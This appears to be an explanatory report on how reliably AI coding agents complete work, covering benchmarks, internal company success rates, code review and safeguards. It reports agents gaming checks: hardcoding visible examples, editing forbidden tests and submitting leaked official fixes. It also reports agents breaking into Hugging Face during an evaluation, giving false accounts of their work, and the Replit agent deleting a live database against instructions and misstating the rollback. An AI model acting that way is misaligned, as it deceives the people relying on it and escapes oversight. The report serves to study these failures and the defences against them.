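- The agent took 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
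- More than half of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement concerned one the agent already knew about.
- Of 826 requirements that the agent reported as done, 255 failed their tests.

The third of these matters most for unattended work, because a developer who relied on the agent's report would have been wrong about nearly a third of its items.

It is easy to read too much into the 8% figure. Code that passes 63% of the tests may save a developer a good deal of time, which the benchmark does not measure. A single overly strict test would also keep a finished assignment from counting as complete, and changes this large create many opportunities for one. Real colleagues might chase the agent for an answer or volunteer what it had forgotten to ask. The breakdown of the agent's mistakes also depends on another language model, which sorted them into categories.

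Other benchmarks also show a gap between partial and complete success, though its size varies a lot. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports an average score of 78.1% on a set of payment integrations from Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) divides ordinary SWE-bench issues among teams of agents that each hold part of the information and authority. The best team resolved 35.2% of 250 scenarios. Even when a team of leading models completed every required step of the process, its code change was wrong 63% to 81% of the time.

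All-or-nothing scoring does not always produce low scores, however. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour days of office work and counts a day as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20%.

### Solutions fitted to the visible examples

People often explain what they want with a few examples, and an agent can make those examples work while neglecting the rest of the request. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentSWE* by having coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers while keeping their layout. For most tasks, the coding agent had a full written requirement and two example cases. It could submit its work repeatedly and see its score on those two cases. The researchers then froze the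 result and graded it on six cases the agent had not seen.

Each of five models built ten new agents from scratch. In 11 of these 50 runs, the work scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of those runs, the agent had written the two examples into the code. The best model averaged 19.1 over all ten tasks.

Overfitting, as this is known, does not explain the whole gap. The researchers chose hidden cases to cover parts of the requirement missing from the examples, so a program that was incomplete but not overfitted would also score badly. Many programs also had more basic faults. In 58% of the hidden trials that the researchers traced, the program broke a basic condition, nearly always by crashing or running out of time.

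Five other tasks provide a cleaner test. In these, the agent had to improve an existing program's benchmark score, and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Part of that difference arises because the researchers kept whichever version did best on the visible cases, and the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck. But they also found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the visible kinds of task. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

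Leaving out the examples would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues repeated two tasks with different numbers of examples, and going from none to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points. Going from two to four did not help, and in one task the score fell by half.

The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Its results also varied greatly between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same task. Individual scores are therefore unreliable, but the gap between visible and hidden cases appeared in every part of the study.

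### Time limits and machines

A score also depends on how long the agent may work and on the computer it uses. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents look for bugs in interactive software, allows eight hours per task. Its best system, Grok 4.6, passed 59.0% of the tasks, taking 12 minutes and costing $6.41 per task on average. Qwen 3.8 Flash came second with 57.5%, averaging 102 minutes and $0.76. Grok would probably have ranked far lower with a limit of one dollar per task, as would Qwen with a limit of one hour.

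More time per case doesn't always close the gap between visible and hidden scores. In AgentSWE, only 15 of 270 hidden trials reached the ten-minute limit. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the ten new agents with 25 minutes per case, no trial reached the limit, but the average score was still 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. The limit on building time had more effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored zero on six of the ten tasks that involved extending an existing program, mostly because it used up its budget without submitting anything.

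The machine used for testing can affect the result even when the code is the same. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has confirmed run properly on its own systems. The 16 missing tasks could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, more than the difference between many leading models. An agent may also fail because its machine runs out of memory, as happened in some of Anthropic's attempts to run 100 agents at once. If a benchmark counts this as a failed task, its score partly reflects the machine as well as the agent.

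### Reward hacking

Weakening the login test to pass it is one form of reward hacking. An agent can also write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, like the agent that copied its two examples into the program. A third form is to look for the solution.

Agents sometimes alter tests even when the instructions forbid it. In SWE-CoWork, 94 assignments explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, and agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. The benchmark uses its own private tests for grading, so these changes were unlikely to raise the score. In a real project, where the existing tests may be the only check, they could have hidden a fault.

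Sometimes the people who set up a benchmark make cheating easy. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro run in which the official fix and the hidden tests were left where the agent could read them. The agent found them and submitted the official fix, which was sure to pass. A grader that examines only the final code cannot distinguish this from an honest success.

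Researchers therefore have to examine what the agent did during the run, as METR does for its time horizons. Automatic screening can produce false alarms. In the SWE-bench Pro case, a filter also flagged a harmless action, which a second review dismissed. When researchers find a run in which the agent cheated, they still have to decide how to count it, a choice that greatly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

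*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures reward hacking without anyone having to read the runs. It takes tasks from existing coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the login example, the agent would still be told to refuse empty passwords, but the test would pass only if a login with an empty password succeeded. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents put the test ahead of the request.

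An agent that passes such a test is not always being dishonest. Programmers often treat a project's tests as the most accurate statement of what the code should do, so the agent might reasonably assume that the instructions were out of date. The agent should still usually stop and point out the contradiction, because if it silently satisfies the test, it has at least failed to tell its user about an important problem.

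The most serious known case happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, outside ordinary software work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

### Why researchers still use automatic tests

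Human judgment is an alternative to tests, but it is slow and expensive. METR paid four maintainers by the hour to review 296 changes. Bjarnason and colleagues needed 60,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified to show how much scores vary by chance, and they could compare that many only because a program graded them.

People also disagree with one another. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, two reviewers who graded the same items separately agreed on 90.4% of them. Most items were passes, so the reviewers would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61. Each agreed slightly more often with the language model that did the official grading than with the other reviewer.

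That model worked from a list of specific checks written by people. Without the list, models graded much more leniently. The researchers asked five models whether an agent had handled a simulated workday well, and four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed the official checks. In many cases, the model described the exact mistake and approved of it.

Reading code is also a poor substitute for running it. Wang and colleagues had a language model review the source code of every agent built from scratch in their study. Excluding the weakest model's work, programs that scored zero on the hidden test cases averaged 44.2 for code quality, only slightly below the others' average of 45.8.

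Another advantage of tests is that people can inspect them. OpenAI pointed to the line that required a function called `get_annotation`, and anyone who doubts the complaint can look it up. A reviewer's sense that a change "isn't quite right" is harder to check. However, publishing a benchmark makes it available for training. SWE-CoWork's code and data are already on GitHub, so later models may do better on it because they were trained on it. Keeping the tests secret would prevent this, but then outsiders could not find faults in them.

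A failed test is generally more informative than a passed one for someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work. In METR's sample, maintainers found a change that the tests had wrongly rejected in only one of 27 tasks, but they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

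## What agents achieve on developers' own work

Developers' requests to coding agents often lack the instructions and grader that come with a benchmark task, and nobody has checked beforehand that the requests can be done. To measure success on them, someone has to review records of real work and judge which attempts succeeded. OpenAI did this for its own research staff's work in two reports in autumn 2026.

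### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) takes its tasks from sessions in which researchers use coding agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort the sessions. It grouped tasks into bands by the estimated time a person would need, and counted only tasks with evidence of how they turned out. For the login repair, that evidence might be that the developer merged the change, or that their next message asked the agent to undo it.

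By this method, success rates rose in several of the bands between January and July. A second report followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without any human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
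|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If the same proportion held in March, when agents finished 13% of these tasks alone, at least 26% succeeded with or without intervention.

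OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows plenty of steering, so the modest unassisted success rates don't contradict the claim. But the unassisted rates are the relevant ones for someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight.

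They also differ widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as agents failing 75% of such tasks, which is too harsh for the reason just given. Part of the gap may be due to length, if monitoring a run tends to be a shorter job. Serving code also has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, while an agent monitoring a run mostly has to notice when something looks wrong.

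Some of the September report's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where the questions went instead. Researchers presumably asked their colleagues less because the agents' answers were good enough, at least for this kind of problem.

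### What could distort the success rates

The September charts leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 out of 100 requests and labels 46% of those as successes, or about 28. The true success rate would be 28% if the other 40 requests all failed and 68% if they all succeeded. It isn't obvious which is closer, because researchers may move on without comment whether they gave up on a bad attempt or were satisfied with the result.

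People also change what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finish 46% of tasks that take researchers two to four hours, but that figure covers only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. Between January and August, OpenAI's staff increased their use of agents for every kind of research activity, notably technical help and monitoring runs. If a team splits its requests equally between monitoring runs and writing serving code, the November success rates average 52%. If it shifts to four monitoring requests for every serving-code request, the average rises to 68%, although the agents are no better.

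The rise from 23% to 46% could also understate how much agents improved. OpenAI says researchers are delegating more long and high-level tasks, so the requests within a band may be getting harder. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents wrote, and the success rates provide very little information about it.

The third problem is that OpenAI used its own AI for grading. In BOBA-Bench, models that reviewed finished code barely did better than guessing. The task is easier for OpenAI's classifier because it can use what happened after the agent finished, but it may still accept an agent's confident summary as true. If it is equally lenient every month, the level would be too high but the trend would be about right. The human times are also estimates, and a twofold error would move a task into the next band.

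OpenAI acknowledges that success rates are "complex to develop and validate". The company has an interest in showing progress, but it also published the 25% figure. The doubling since March is large enough that it probably reflects real improvement, though the 46% figure is much less certain.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

METR's time horizons for the best models are many hours long, which seems hard to reconcile with agents finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Naam argued in November 2026 that the two cannot be reconciled and that people should trust the company data. He used OpenAI's figures and data on AI use inside Google from Google's published model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

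Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to METR time horizons at 80% success. He also used the horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. He then divided each horizon by the task length at which the companies' agents succeed 80% of the time in real use.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
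|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI scores of the leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Twelve minutes sounds too short for agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but it is roughly what the published figures imply. A curve of METR's kind through the two bands, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives these horizons:

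| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam also says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts, and this calculation shows how that can happen while success rates double. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. But the 80% horizon lies far outside the two bands, so small errors in the success rates change it a lot. If the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks were 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

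Naam responds to three objections. The first is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from, and converting from it does seem to inflate his largest ratios. The 26.7-hour horizon is for 80% success, whereas METR's 27 hours for the best public models is for only 50% success. If those models' 80% horizon is 17% to 23% of their 50% horizon, as in METR's corrected data for earlier models, it is about 4.6 to 6.2 hours. That is 23 to 31 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is far below 133 times but still a very large gap.

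Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published comparable detail. Anthropic's lead could explain part of the last row, which compares two companies' internal results with the leading models anywhere. It can't explain the first row, where the ratios for the companies' own models are still 33 and 41.

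Third, some real requests are impossible. Nearly all of METR's tasks have a known solution, while a researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when no one could. This has a strong effect at high success rates, since even a perfect agent could not reach 80% at any task length if more than a fifth of requests were impossible. A fifth is only a guess, but if exactly that share of the requests in both bands were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% and 44% of the possible ones in October. The 80% horizon on possible requests would then be 44 minutes instead of 16, which narrows the gap by a factor of nearly three.

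The quantities differ in two more ways. METR's contractors, who are new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone could account for much of a gap of 23 to 31 times. OpenAI's unassisted rate also excludes any task in which a researcher intervened, even if the researcher had changed their mind about what they wanted or the agent could have finished without help, whereas nobody intervenes in a METR run.

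The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Naam is right that nobody should take a 27-hour horizon to mean they can hand over 27 hours of office work. But his ratios are a poor measure of how wrong METR's chart is, because the two measurements use different tasks, base their times on different people and define success differently.

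### Tasks graded by the people who do them

Epoch AI avoids the problem of AI graders by having its staff judge whether AI could do their jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the AI's work against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

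In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% does not mean they did 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do, and a researcher who read only the report could easily have believed it.

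The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, scores will stay low even as models improve.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the top two on its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with any success rate based on a company's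 models grading its own agents.

Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, and its tasks are mostly research and analysis. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had a better harness, so the gain isn't due to the models alone. The index gives no partial credit, which helps explain why its scores are much lower than Epoch's.

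### Whether agents save developers time

Whether an agent saves developers time depends on how long its work takes to check as well as how often it succeeds. METR measured the effect of AI on completion time in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

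The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers who needed little help understanding their own code, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The developers' mistaken impression is harder to dismiss, because many claims about AI and productivity come from asking people how much faster they work. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey of the company's staff. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the wording and detail of the questions, and its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions.

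METR then ran a follow-up study with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but that the experiment no longer gives a reliable estimate of how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without the tools.

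Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and an agent would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The agent would cut the total from ten hours to seven and a half. If the developer withholds the five tasks that the agent is good at from the study, the measured benefit is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

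Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone starts three tasks together and finishes them all 90 minutes later, each task took 90 minutes by the clock, or 30 minutes if the time is divided equally. If each task would have taken an hour without AI, the first method shows a slowdown and the second a doubling of speed.

A randomised trial was the best evidence available in 2025 because it compared the same developers with and without AI. Such trials become harder to run as developers come to depend on the tools, because those who gain the most are the least willing to work without them. METR is looking into alternatives, including software that analyses transcripts of agents' work and estimates how much time was saved. That would have the same problems as OpenAI's method, including having to guess how long a person would have taken.

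### Who can see the evidence

Only the companies have the records behind these success rates, so outsiders can check them only if a company gives them access. Anthropic let METR staff work at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says their work amounted to about two and a half full-time positions. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

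METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, rather than the share of tasks that agents complete. It put the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study.

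Access to internal data changed the result. METR's estimate was 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could attribute the whole change to a single jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

Readers cannot examine most of the key evidence, however, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions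 and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have reached a different conclusion from it.

Anthropic's August report shows why private access is useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated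 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR did receive the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. METR had more freedom at Anthropic, which announced in October that six METR staff had access much like that of employees, and that the company could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports.

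In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Assessors with access to the research staff's sessions could grade a random sample by hand, including tasks with uncertain outcomes, to check how accurate the 46% figure is.

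## Checking agents' work and limiting the damage of failures

An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be useful if something catches the failures before they do harm. The agent's report might reveal a failure, or a reviewer, a test or another program might find it. If a failure goes unnoticed, the damage depends on what the agent had access to and whether anyone can undo what it did.

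### The agent's own report

Developers returning to finished work usually read the agent's closing message first. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with logs of the agents' actions. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers had agreed to record, mostly with Claude Code. On average, a closing message mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions.

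This low coverage is less worrying than it sounds. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report of that length could cover at most 7% of such a session. Readers also don't need a list of every file the agent opened. It matters more that reports were almost equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code, so a sparse report is a weak sign that the code needs changes.

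The researchers also found that when agents departed from their stated plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done. Part of this pattern results from how the measure is defined, because a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log if the log contains every planned step in order.

The researchers' attempt to count false claims failed. When simple matching rules could not settle a claim, they had a language model decide whether the log supported it. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand and accepted 36%, while the model had accepted 67%. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.61 for the two reviewers in CoworkerBench. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from their overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. In one of the claims they rejected by hand, an agent reported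 that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used human reviewers instead. The researchers drew a random sample of sessions from the same collection, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims with the record, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Their accuracy figures for a later experiment imply that about one claim in five was false or unsupported. An unsupported claim can still be true, and developers who publish their sessions may not be typical.

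The researchers also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. This sample leaves out false claims that users didn't notice. In 69% of the cases, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. Sorting out such a problem took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time users spent reading and thinking.

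Software can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Checking claims is easier than judging finished code, because the log often shows whether a claim is true. Models in BOBA-Bench did barely better than guessing when they judged finished code. But code can still be broken when the report about it is accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector might teach them to evade it.

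### Review by people

Reading an agent's code takes much longer than reading its report, and agents have greatly increased the amount of code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured the effect using data on 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared the change in each firm's work after it adopted AI tools with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them.

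After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tickets they closed in Jira, a program for tracking software work, did not rise significantly. The researchers can rule out a rise of more than 12%, but not a smaller one. Firms might have been closing larger tickets, so the researchers also estimated how long each ticket would take an engineer, and found no change.

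Slower code review offset much of the gain from coding agents. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting Ars Technica's account of the underlying paper, reports that the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each request, and the share of requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled. The share of workers doing reviews rose by only 14%.

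A modest increase in submitted code can cause long review delays. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 20 changes a day and its developers submit 18. If submissions rise by 23%, to about 22 a day, the backlog grows by about two changes a day until reviewers work faster or developers submit less.

These estimates come from the August 2026 version of the paper. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update with data from 655 firms up to August. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan, found that some of the extra work does reach users. Compared with developers who did not use AI, those with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, so much of the gain in coding was lost before release.

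A company can avoid a review queue by reviewing less thoroughly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests. They reached that target in April 2026. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

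The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is mildly reassuring, but with twice as many changes, a flat rate means twice as many reversals. A company also reverses a change only if it notices a fault, and people who look less closely may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues chose a company unusually well placed to benefit from AI, so other companies may gain less.

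*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. An approval given after ten seconds still counts as a review, so these figures don't measure how carefully reviewers checked the changes.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

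### Independent tests, second models and proofs

An agent that misunderstands a request can write tests that repeat the mistake, so the team should write the important tests itself, based on the requirement, and store them where the agent can't edit them. For the login repair, one such test would submit an empty password and check that the login is refused. If the agent weakened its own copy of the test, the team's copy would still fail if the code accepted an empty password. These tests only cover the cases somebody thought of, though, and writing them takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

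A second model can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail. They also cite a mathematical result that a chain of agents with no new outside information can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if it runs the program or receives evidence that the first agent lacked.

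A machine-checked proof covers every case its statement describes. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

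The proven statement can be narrow, however. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a proof about a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs that run without crashing but give the wrong answer.

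A proof of this kind would not have caught the login bug, because code that lets people in without a password can be free of memory errors. To rule out the bug, someone would have to state the requirement that no login succeeds without the correct password, and then prove that the code meets it. That proof would still not cover a stolen password or a second way into the application that the requirement left out.

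### Three failures and the missing checks

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and hosts applications. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had been using it for more than a week to build an application. The application's live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the database. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

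The agent had write access to live data, and Lemkin's instruction was only text in its prompt, which the harness did not enforce. Without a saved copy, the deletion would have been irreversible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Either measure would have stopped this command from reaching the live data. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a failure lowers an average success rate no more than a harmless formatting error does.

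Two cases that Yang and colleagues published in 2026 did less damage but could easily have gone unnoticed. In one, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for the old version, which was still running. The new version had not started. Nothing irreversible had happened, but if the fix had been meant to close a security hole, the team would have believed the service was safe while the hole stayed open. Comparing the version number in the health check with that of the new code would have exposed the mistake.

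In the other case, an agent had to resolve conflicts in a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, where the pull request came from. The agent had permission to create that branch, and anyone could delete it. The agent hadn't checked the pull request itself, which still showed the conflicts. The user looked there and asked about them, and the agent eventually pushed the work to the right place.

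Stories like these help identify causes, but they can't show how often agents fail. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate rates from them because nobody has recorded how many jobs went well. SWE-chat gives a rough idea of how often agents run risky commands. In it, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting a project's shared history. There was about one match for every five sessions. Many were probably harmless, since developers routinely delete folders of temporary files. The patterns would also miss a database deleted through an ordinary maintenance command.

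### Ordinary safeguards

The methods companies have long used to protect live systems from staff mistakes also work for coding agents. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving it no more access than an untrusted program would get. The software around the agent has to enforce these limits, because a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

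A permission prompt makes the harness pause until a person approves an action. Prompts work best when they are rare, because people soon stop reading frequent ones. Prompting for every action would interrupt a typical SWE-chat session 59 times. Prompting only for commands that match the patterns above would interrupt about once in five sessions, but someone then has to choose the patterns well and include commands that change live data.

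An isolated environment gives the agent a copy of the project on a separate machine, with no passwords for live systems and little or no internet access. If the agent deletes the test database, the real one is unaffected. Isolation can be weaker than its operators believe, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so it should not be the only safeguard. Isolation also has to end, because the finished code is useful only once it leaves the isolated machine.

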